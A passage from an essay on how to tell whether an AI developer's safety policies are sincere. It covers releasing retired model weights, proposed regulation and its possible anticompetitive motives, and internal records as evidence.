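| An outside researcher finds something embarrassing | It helps to verify and publish the finding | It delays publication or ends the researcher's access |

Developers could take the test in the first row today. Many open-weight models are now more capable than the retired Claude Opus 3, whose weights Anthropic still keeps private. Publishing those weights would probably give attackers little they can't already download, and would let outside researchers study the model more closely. There may be good safety reasons to keep the weights private. For example, they might help people find jailbreaks for newer Claude models. But Anthropic would have to explain those reasons, because the general argument about dangerous capabilities hardly applies to a model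 this old.

Proposals for new laws are harder to interpret. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments and limits on using AI to build its successors. A sincere developer would want such rules to apply to every company, because then being cautious wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. But the rules could also burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic, as those who accuse it of regulatory capture suspect. To distinguish these motives, it would help to know details such as whether the rules would exempt small developers and whether they would require Anthropic to do anything it isn't already doing.

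The most direct evidence would be records from before a decision became public. An inspector could see what danger the staff described, how much revenue executives expected to lose, and whether they had rejected a cheaper measure that would have worked just as well. Records of recalls that staff proposed and executives turned down would be especially useful, because companies never announce those cases.
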